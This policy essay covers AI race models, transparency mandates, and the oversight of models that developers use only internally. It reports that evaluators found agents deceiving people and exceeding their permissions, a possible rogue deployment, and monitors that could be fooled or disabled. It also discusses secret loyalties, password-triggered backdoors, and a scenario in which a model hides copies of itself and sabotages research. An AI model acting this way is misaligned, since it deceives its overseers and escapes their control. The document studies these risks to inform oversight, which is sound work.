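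Nobody has measured how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low in a new field, where nobody knows which ideas will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 2023 they considered advanced AI a distant prospect and warned against hype about it. The steps look clearer now that OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher, so the hazard of publicising capabilities has probably grown. But three companies have each led the GPQA Diamond ranking, so small leads have not yet settled who stays in front.

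### Races for missiles, satellites and bombs

History offers examples of each effect, though none is a clean test. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and his co-authors argue that the Americans took a risky course because they thought they were behind and did not know the true position. Better information might have calmed this race, but the Soviet government wanted to appear strong and had no wish to provide it.

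Openness seems to have intensified the race when the United States and the Soviet Union were closely matched. The United States had underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and did not hurry its own until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. After a failed attempt in December, it put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. By contrast, South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and built six bombs without setting off a race with its rivals.

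In these cases, governments sped up or held back after learning, or failing to learn, about a rival. The cases provide less evidence about safety, because building 1,000 missiles is different from skipping the tests on one, and the missile race had no single winner. South Africa's secrecy may have prevented a race, but it also hid a nuclear arsenal from anyone who might have objected to it.

The atomic bomb project fits the models more closely because its builders worried that a test could cause a global disaster. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the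 US government to allow time for more calculations. The team found this very unlikely, but some members remained worried until after the first test. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason for the hurry. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can watch one another and change course, so information about rivals has another use. A company may agree to slow down if it can see whether its rival does the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of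 a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or advance at rate g.

Suppose outsiders see a new model only when its developer deploys it, after a delay L. A company that secretly stops pacing can then build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, the company gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races in response. A longer delay increases the incentive to cheat.

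Whether transparency can prevent this depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. If the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing even with full and immediate transparency. If the risk is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing however long information is delayed. Between those levels, they can sustain it if the delay is short enough. Disclosing internal models, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR, could therefore allow pacing that would otherwise fail.

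This result casts some doubt on the hope that a check will slow the race whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is easy and both companies know it, the risk may be too low for either to hold back, even with transparency. If the danger is obvious and extreme, they can hold back without transparency. Transparency makes the most difference between these extremes, but even there it only makes restraint possible, because racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay. The model also assumes that both companies know the risk, whereas real developers disagree about how hard alignment is.

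Faster information can also undermine a slowdown. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop for good but cannot be sure that a rival is rational enough to do the same. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. When news travels faster, each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so a moderate increase in speed can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. A larger increase restores it. This happens when the companies have middling trust in each other, whereas with very little trust they race regardless.

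### What the models leave out

The models in Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. include only competitors, with no regulator who could act on what a disclosure reveals. If a regulator learned enough to enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8 on every team, the risk of disaster could not exceed 20%, whatever the teams knew about one another. In the example with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk with private information is 33%. Developers could also report to the regulator in confidence, which would leave their rivals no better informed.

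These models also do not distinguish between disclosing capabilities and disclosing safety practices. A company may hurry if it learns that a rival has a stronger model, but it may relax if it learns that the rival has spent two months testing that model and will not use it until an auditor agrees. A company that can verify its rival's precautions can promise to match them, a kind of bargain that teams cannot make when they each choose once and simultaneously.

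The models also treat a team's capability as fixed, although disclosure could show rivals which research to pursue. If that halved the leader's advantage, the leader's safety level under public information would also halve, unless the original lead had been more than enough for complete safety. This is a reason to publish what an AI model can do without publishing how its developer built it.

The models leave out power grabs. A winning team whose AI works as intended scores 1, whether it uses the AI to cure diseases or to abolish elections. Enmity between teams reflects how much the losers may dislike the result, but the models omit effects on anyone outside the race. They therefore include the benefits of ignorance about rivals but not the help this ignorance gives to anyone planning a takeover.

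## Transparency mandates: what is disclosed, and to whom

A transparency mandate can help outsiders notice a power grab without revealing everything that would help rivals race. Whether it does depends on which facts a developer must disclose, who receives them, and whether anyone verifies them. One law might require a company to post its best internal test scores on its website, where every competitor could see them and readers would have to rely on the company's honesty. Another might require it to give a regulator a record of who used its chips, and let an inspector compare that record with the machines. This record would stay private and be harder to fake than the scores.

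Developers have not always kept voluntary promises to disclose. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

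A transparency mandate does not require a company to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Whistleblower protection, a separate measure, shields employees who reveal wrongdoing, but it works only if one of them knows about it and is willing to speak. An expert group advising California recommended both transparency and whistleblower protection, along with outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report*. The first two make each other more useful. Once a company has to report a fact, an employee who sees a false report knows that the company has broken the law.

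### Who receives the facts

Public disclosure lets people protest, vote or stop buying a product, but it also informs rivals. A regulator can keep a company's secrets, but a report that goes only to the executive branch won't warn anyone outside it if the head of state is the one seizing power. Legislators can change the law if they are told in time. Auditors can understand technical records that would mean little to a legislator. A company's own staff also need information, because engineers can't refuse to help build something if they don't know what it is. Kokotajlo expects only a few teams and the leadership to know what the newest systems can do.

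Companies already sort some information by audience. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes three tiers of reporting on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing everything might draw attention to ways to misuse AI.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for disclosure about internal models. It covers any model whose work shapes the developer's own research or systems, even if customers can use the same model, and divides the facts to be disclosed into four categories.

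| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; large differences from public models | Outsiders can judge the danger and the pace of progress | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; hours of work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how much harm an accident could do | Rivals learn how the company works, and critics may object |
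| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; misalignment test results | Experts can check the safeguards and find weaknesses | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Who has access; forbidden uses; how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge insider threats and concentrated control | Fear of embarrassment discourages companies from examining themselves |

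Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary and give sensitive details confidentially to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would submit a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changed significantly. Without the second condition, a report could describe a model that a newer one had already replaced. Anthropic, for example, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. But the company would have to decide for itself what counted as a significant change.

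### Capability levels

Someone plotting to seize power gains a great deal if nobody else knows how capable the newest model is. Legislators are unlikely to prepare for AI that can plan a cyberattack or run a propaganda campaign if the best model they have seen can do neither. Disclosing what the newest model can do keeps them from being caught by surprise.

Even specialists' views of AI progress can be badly out of date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz discusses METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic and notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The data on unreleased models ruled out that argument and supported METR's estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected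 AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Capability scores are also among the facts most likely to provoke rivals. In the race models, publicity is most dangerous when developers are nearly tied and small leads are decisive. A law could avoid some of this danger by requiring broad descriptions instead of exact scores. A company might disclose that its internal model was far better than its public one at finding software flaws, without revealing that it was three weeks ahead of a competitor. Charnock and colleagues include large differences between internal and public models among the four disclosures they would require first. Anthropic has already gone further. Before releasing Mythos, it published detailed scores and reported a large advance in the model's hacking ability.

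However, a company can slant a broad description more easily than a score, for example by calling a dangerous advance an improvement. If the company gave an auditor the exact results, the auditor could check the description without rivals seeing the numbers.

### Who uses the computing power, and for what

A secret AI workforce has to run on chips, so records of who used those chips, and for what tasks, could expose a power grab while it was still being prepared. Kokotajlo asks whether a company with AGI would keep track of who was using it for what. In his examples of requests the company might face, the military wants help with its next war, lawyers want to win lawsuits, security staff want to know which employees are leaking, and everyone with access asks for advice on politics, from office disputes to national strategy.

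A company-wide total would miss much of this. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the monthly average share of internal computing power that goes to the models doing this sensitive work. Suppose an executive diverts 5% of the company's internal computing power to a private project for three days of a 30-day month. If that power comes from other models, the reported share rises by only half a percentage point. If it comes from other projects using the same models, the share doesn't change. An auditor would need records for individual users and tasks to detect the diversion.

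Publishing totals may also do more to provoke rivals. Competitors would see a sudden shift of computing power towards automated research as a sign that a company was trying to pull ahead. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors might respond by racing. If publishing only a summary would not prevent this, they recommend disclosing the figures only to regulators or to third parties bound to secrecy. For computing power, confidential disclosure is therefore both better at catching someone plotting a power grab and less likely to start a race.

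A list of who can use each model would directly expose exclusive access while revealing little about research to rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and what restrictions apply, partly because this shows how concentrated control has become. Yet none of the four disclosures the proposal puts first covers access, so a company could make all four while only its chief executive had unrestricted access to its best model.

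One of those four priorities is the share of changes to a company's training systems that human experts review, and how they review them. A reviewer might notice someone inserting a secret loyalty, or an AI model tampering with its successor, so outsiders could treat a low figure as a warning of both dangers. But if a company published that it had stopped reviewing most changes, its rivals might decide that they had to stop reviewing theirs to keep up. Charnock and colleagues see little downside to disclosing the scale and methods of review. They suggest that companies report a fuller version, which would also track the defects found, privately to regulators because it could reveal gaps in oversight.

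### The rules a model learns

Developers can write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. The important rules for preventing a power grab are those that cover what the model should do when the people giving it orders disagree or break the law. Kokotajlo asks whether a model should side with the government or the company's leadership when the two conflict, and whether it should defy its instructions and alert the public if its developers become corrupt.

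If developers publish the rules their models are trained to follow, lawmakers and soldiers can object before they come to depend on a model. Forethought gives the example of robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Anyone who read those rules could see that no rule covered conflicts between the two. A developer that wanted its model to obey one person would have to either publish that rule, which people would reject, or train the model on different rules from the ones it published.

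Publishing a model's rules does little to prevent that second kind of deception. A model can follow its published rules in every ordinary conversation and still serve the developer's chief executive when he gives a secret password. Auditors would need access to the training data and the model's internals to look for such a loyalty, and even then they might not find it. The published rules would at least give them a standard to test against and make any hidden exception plainly illegitimate.

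Publishing the written rules a model is trained to follow should rarely make rivals hurry, since the rules reveal little about how capable the model is or how to build it. Charnock and colleagues note that describing alignment methods, such as training a model on a constitution, generally exposes no specific weakness in the model's safeguards. Publishing the rules may be useful even if alignment proves hard, because researchers need to know a model's intended aims to tell whether it has departed from them.

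### Safeguards

Safeguards include software that monitors AI agents for misconduct, limits on what the agents can access, and requirements for human approval. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the developer has missed. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. US and British government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards.

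Publishing the details could help an attacker, an insider or a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish a general account and keep the working details for regulators and evaluators. It matters a great deal for preventing power grabs whether those evaluators can also see how the company monitors its own leaders, because a monitor that flags suspicious agents won't stop an executive who can switch it off.

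Evidence that a rival has good safeguards can ease the pressure to race, and a company may want to match those safeguards to protect its own reputation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR treats competitors as one of the main audiences for this evidence. She writes that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share detailed information privately. Their researchers mostly learn about one another's safety work from public reports, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy it.

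Evidence of poor safeguards could also encourage recklessness. A developer might point to a careless competitor and argue that its own practices add little danger by comparison. Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems before using it widely inside the company. A rival that had done no such testing might add a day, while one that had planned a week might decide that a day was enough. Because disclosure could lead to either outcome, it works better alongside a minimum standard.

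### Training methods

The code, data and techniques used to produce a model would be valuable evidence of a secret loyalty. They could show when somebody added unusual training data, who approved it, and which later models learned from the altered one. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which models belong to the same family, partly so that others can trace how traits pass between them.

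Training methods are also what a competitor would most like to copy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted much of METR's November assessment because the information was commercially sensitive and because explaining what was driving its faster progress could give others "a roadmap". In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

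McCandlish's argument is a good one against publication, because a rival that learns how to go faster can do so even if it was already trying its hardest. It is much weaker against showing the material to a regulator. He also had a commercial interest in secrecy, and readers of the redacted report cannot tell how much of the missing text would have helped competitors. An independent person with access to the full version could judge that.

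Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing information about model families to auditors and regulators first, and to the public after a short delay. The delay would make the information less useful to rivals if methods went out of date quickly. A more radical proposal would publish nearly all frontier research, including algorithms and code, while keeping the weights secret, but it is part of a plan in which every developer slows down.

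### Opening the newest models to outsiders

Kokotajlo's essay for the AI Futures Project proposes more than periodic reports. Chief executives would first declare that building AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed.

Once its models reached agreed scores, a company would post a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was still using internally, so that they could search for faults and work on alignment. It would also publish and regularly update a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that its work does not endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

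These measures would make exclusive access harder to maintain, since thousands of people outside the company could use the same models as its executives. Access would still be unequal, because a researcher with a small usage allowance could learn that a model was a brilliant political strategist, while the company could run a million copies of it. Researchers would also struggle to find a loyalty triggered only by a secret password, because they could talk to the model but not inspect its weights.

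Readers of the essay warned about misuse. Companies do not usually share "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, even with academics. Yet a plotter would most want these versions, and leaving them out would let executives keep exclusive access to them. One reader suggested giving each researcher a small allowance and having people check about 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI. If 10,000 researchers each had 100 conversations a week, people would read 1,000 of the million transcripts each week.

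Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would cause an intense race, which someone reckless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind partly because companies already seemed to be racing about as hard as they could, so announcements would add little pressure. He also expected the Chinese government to discover the most important facts through spying. Secrecy around the Manhattan Project had left Congress knowing less about it than Stalin did.

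He had also seen openness as a choice between total secrecy and giving away the weights. He came to prefer something between them, in which the public knows what a system can do and scientists can study it, but terrorists cannot take a copy. He had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, too. His earlier plan was for good people to build AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it.

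The argument about spying is stronger for China than for American competitors. A reader pointed out that US companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. They could therefore learn a lot from a leaderboard. With access to the models, they might also train their own on the outputs (distillation). Another worry was that careful companies may also be the best at keeping secrets. If so, a mandate would reveal the most about the developers that people would least like to see lose their lead.

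Much depends on the size of the speed-up, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Kokotajlo's April 2025 claim that companies were already racing as hard as they could has also become less secure, because Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training in 2026 to improve safety. A developer that has slowed down can speed up again if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may stay slow for longer if it can see that the rival has slowed down too.

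### A trial at four companies

METR tested part of this idea in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used those models. No Chinese developer took part, and neither did Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

METR investigated what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems, and combined the results with the companies' information and records of past incidents.

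METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined attempt to shut it down. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

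The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish it or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which the agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power.

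Monitoring worked better than this behaviour might suggest. The models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors could read it, and real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions. The systems varied in quality, though. METR reports that its researcher inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes, so METR concluded that a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

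That conclusion is less reassuring about people than about AI models. Rein had access to internal systems, and no monitor was reading his thoughts. A skilled employee plotting a power grab would have the same advantages. METR's definition of a rogue deployment also excludes agents that an executive runs in secret, because they have a human's permission. METR could use the same kind of access to investigate how executives use models, but it would have to ask different questions.

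The exercise showed that competing companies will let the same outsider examine their internal models. The main conclusions described the companies' agents as a group, so the public learned about the danger without learning which company was ahead. METR argues that it could repeat the assessment regularly, which would suit risks from internal use better than studying one model when it goes on sale. Four companies agreeing to one assessment is weak evidence about what they would do if the results were more damaging.

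Cotra supports publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind such investigations, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of relying on the evaluator's judgement. Publication also makes it easier to spot an evaluator that is incompetent or too friendly to a company. But she acknowledges that limited staff time and redactions to protect intellectual property prevent full disclosure. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, it published an account of its methods but not its prompts or code.

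### Who checks, and who controls the findings

A written report is hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a false report against them. That risk may restrain a company that wants to skip some tests and stay in business, but it should matter much less to someone who expects to control the regulator by the time anybody discovers the lie. Verification is therefore more important for protecting against a power grab than against ordinary haste.

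In September 2026 the leaders of frontier companies endorsed embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that these evaluators test the developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo, which evaluates models for signs of secretly working against their developers, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore them.

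Cotra doubts that checking companies' claims should come first. She argues that their statements about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Even a good score may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. She wants evaluators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe.

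Her objection applies less to many of the facts that would expose a power grab. An auditor can check whether five people or 500 have access to a model, or whether a chief executive's account has monitoring switched on, without solving a scientific problem. Secret loyalties are the exception, since they may be as hard to find as any other hidden aim. A mandate could start with records of access and computing use while the science of alignment develops.

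Companies still decide much of what evaluators can see and publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The two groups said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged making some decisions with the aim of not discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in.

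Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Two people familiar with negotiations in early October 2026 said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publications, weeks after both endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

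One proposal in those talks would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make them less likely to carry secrets to a rival, but it would also make it harder for one group to compare several companies, as METR did in the spring.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate pledge that six companies made at the White House that month. The pledge, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as voluntary, committed the companies to working with "an independent external auditor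 or evaluator" but did not specify how the reviews should work.

A company that invites an evaluator can decline to invite it again. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its work but relies on companies for access and free use of their models. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence. It would also let someone other than the company decide which facts would help a rival and which would only embarrass the company's leaders.

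## Models used only inside the company

A company has the most control over what outsiders can learn about a model when the model has no outside users. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a system in development, an internally deployed system already does useful work. Staff are testing a model when they give it tasks to find out what it can do or how it behaves, but they have deployed it once they merge code it wrote into the company's software or act on its advice.

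In practice, testing and use overlap. In Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected developers to discover many of a model's abilities, both useful and harmful, by working with it. Staff may therefore rely on a model before anyone has examined it properly.

### How internal use differs from release

Before selling a model, a company usually trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and usage limits. Its employees may have a helpful-only version, which tries to comply with every request. Kwon and Casper think companies accept the added risk because they know who their employees are and get more useful work from an unrestricted model. Companies also have less commercial reason to fix an internal model's faults, since those faults won't drive customers away.

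Internal models can have much wider permissions than released ones. Customers reach a released model through an interface that limits and logs each use. An internal research model might read and change the company's private code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. Some employees may be able to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. Stix and colleagues cite reports that the system prompt of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's AI company, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, and the instruction became news. If somebody put a similar instruction into a model that only a few executives used, people outside the company would probably never hear of it.

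Companies also give internal models more important work. Kwon and Casper mention analysing detailed records of users' behaviour, planning strategy from confidential information, and designing AI experiments. Because internal models help build later models, decisions about their use also affect people who only use released products.

When a company releases a model, customers report faults, researchers probe it and competitors study it. A model used only internally gets none of this outside scrutiny. Regulators cannot reliably tell which internal systems exist, let alone what they can do. By contrast, nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit their plans before trials begin.

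METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing an AI model just before release can be too late. Such testing makes sense for a car, because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model could cause harm while still inside the company. Employees could misuse it, it could pursue aims of its own, or somebody could steal it. Switching the model off would end the first two dangers but not the third, because a thief can run a copy.

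Stix and colleagues had to guess at some of this because, as they acknowledged, they had no public evidence of what permissions internal models had. In a trial at four companies in early 2026, METR found real monitoring systems, though their quality varied, so internal use is not always unsupervised.

Stix and colleagues found a few examples of how long companies keep models to themselves. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI held back Voice Engine, which imitates voices, for more than a year, apparently out of caution. Safe Superintelligence, another developer, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it may never release its earlier models.

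In April 2025, Stix and colleagues expected delays in releasing models to grow. A model that can do an AI researcher's job might be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and keeping it off the market stops rivals from using it. The largest developers have kept selling strong models since then, and sales help pay for their chips. But in October 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models that were better than anything it sold, so a company can keep selling strong models without releasing its best ones.

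### How a few executives could exploit unrestricted access

Stix and colleagues describe an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. This could begin as an ordinary security measure, with the company limiting who can use the model because a leak would help competitors. At the extreme, only the chief executive might have access, with even the board excluded. Exclusive access can therefore arise before anyone who has it does anything wrong.

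The group then uses a helpful-only version, perhaps with the monitors off because the work is confidential. Its members might first ask for an analysis of a competitor, then for a lobbying plan, and later for a way to get rid of a troublesome director. Stix and colleagues think a group could move towards seizing power deliberately, or gradually without anyone having planned it.

The cost of a private project might not reveal it. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An executive who spent $20,000 a day on a private project would look like any other heavy user to someone who checked only the bill.

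The group could try to plant a secret loyalty if it controlled a model that helps train its successor. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes such loyalties from political bias and from basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it receives a particular phrase. Bias is often easy to detect because it appears in ordinary answers, though it can be hard to remove. Stix and colleagues warn that even a lone employee with enough access might plant a loyalty that passes from each model to the next. An executive would have an advantage over that employee because he could order a reviewer to approve a change instead of hiding it from the reviewer.

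The group could also gain power through the company's normal business. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company staffed mostly by AI could outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any sector. Governments might come to depend on the company for strategic advice or intelligence analysis. Its leaders could then gain political power without being elected, and possibly without ever planning a coup.

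Planting a hidden loyalty in a model is still harder than removing people from its access list, because it would involve people who might talk. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assisted their research and rarely contributed fully autonomously, so a plotter would have to recruit or deceive some of the researchers.

Opinions differ about how soon this could matter. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that AI could cause mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. The magazine calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and reports that most people who worry about such disasters expect them to be years away.

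### How models speed up work on their successors

AI progress inside a company can accelerate out of public view even if no one is plotting a power grab. Stix and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as a loop in which each new model takes over the previous one's job of helping the company's researchers, and each handover can bring a sudden jump in ability.

They illustrate the possible scale with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency was improving threefold a year, and suppose that AI systems doing research raise this to ninefold. Two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so the company would make what was previously a year's progress every six months.

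Stix and colleagues call a rise from threefold to ninefold yearly gains a tripling of the rate, but progress is only twice as fast, because two ordinary years of threefold gains also multiply to nine. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year, enough for the company to make an ordinary year's progress in four months.

Anthropic may already have reached roughly the speed in the example, though on a different measure. METR's estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled draws on benchmark scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz, the figure was about 1.7 before METR counted the newest internal models, a small difference compared with the uncertainty.

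METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training computation. This supports a warning from Stix and colleagues that a company could speed up through better software without buying an unusual number of chips. Someone who tracked only chip purchases would have seen nothing to explain the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself urged caution about the figure, because the benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

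If alignment is hard, the loop could also teach a model to evade its overseers. Stix and colleagues imagine a model told to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training by two-thirds, so its developers give it more computing power and independence. Later it runs into ethics reviews and legal delays, and finds ways around some of them. If training rewards the faster results, it also strengthens the model's tendency to evade people. Eventually the model hides copies of itself and sabotages research that might expose it.

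This outcome depends on developers repeatedly rewarding evasion without noticing it. The rule-breaking METR found in the spring partly supports this scenario, though METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain lasting power outside artificial tests.

If alignment is easy, the same loop gives the company's leaders obedient AI that improves faster than outsiders realise.

Keeping models inside the company has a less clear effect on the race between developers. Stix and colleagues suggest that withholding models, and news about them, could slow the race, since rivals would have less to copy or react to. But secrecy can lead a developer to overestimate its rivals, as the United States once overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and to cut safety work to close a gap that does not exist.

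### The size of a hidden lead

A delay of a few months in releasing a model can hide a large difference in ability. METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as how long people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

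A lead of L months therefore multiplies the horizon by 2^(L/3.6), so a six-month lead multiplies it by about 3.2. The table applies this formula to leads of three to nine months, the range that Kokotajlo guessed for the delay between achieving a new capability and announcing it. The formula assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones.

| Hidden lead | Number of doublings | Increase in task length | If outsiders know of a 27-hour model |
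|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.83 | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 153 hours |

The public model can do tasks that take a skilled person less than a 40-hour working week. The unreleased model can do tasks that take a little over one week, about two weeks or nearly four weeks. If internal research speeds up, the same release delay will leave a larger gap between the two models. For example, if a company doubles its pace of research but still releases models six months late, the gap will equal a year's progress at the old pace.

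A model that can handle tasks 5.7 times as long does not make research 5.7 times as fast, because other work still takes time. In a 100-day project, for example, coding might take 60 days, and choosing experiments and interpreting their results might take 40. A model that makes coding ten times as fast would shorten the project to 46 days, making the research about 2.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 40 days.

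Models are still weak at some of that other work. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

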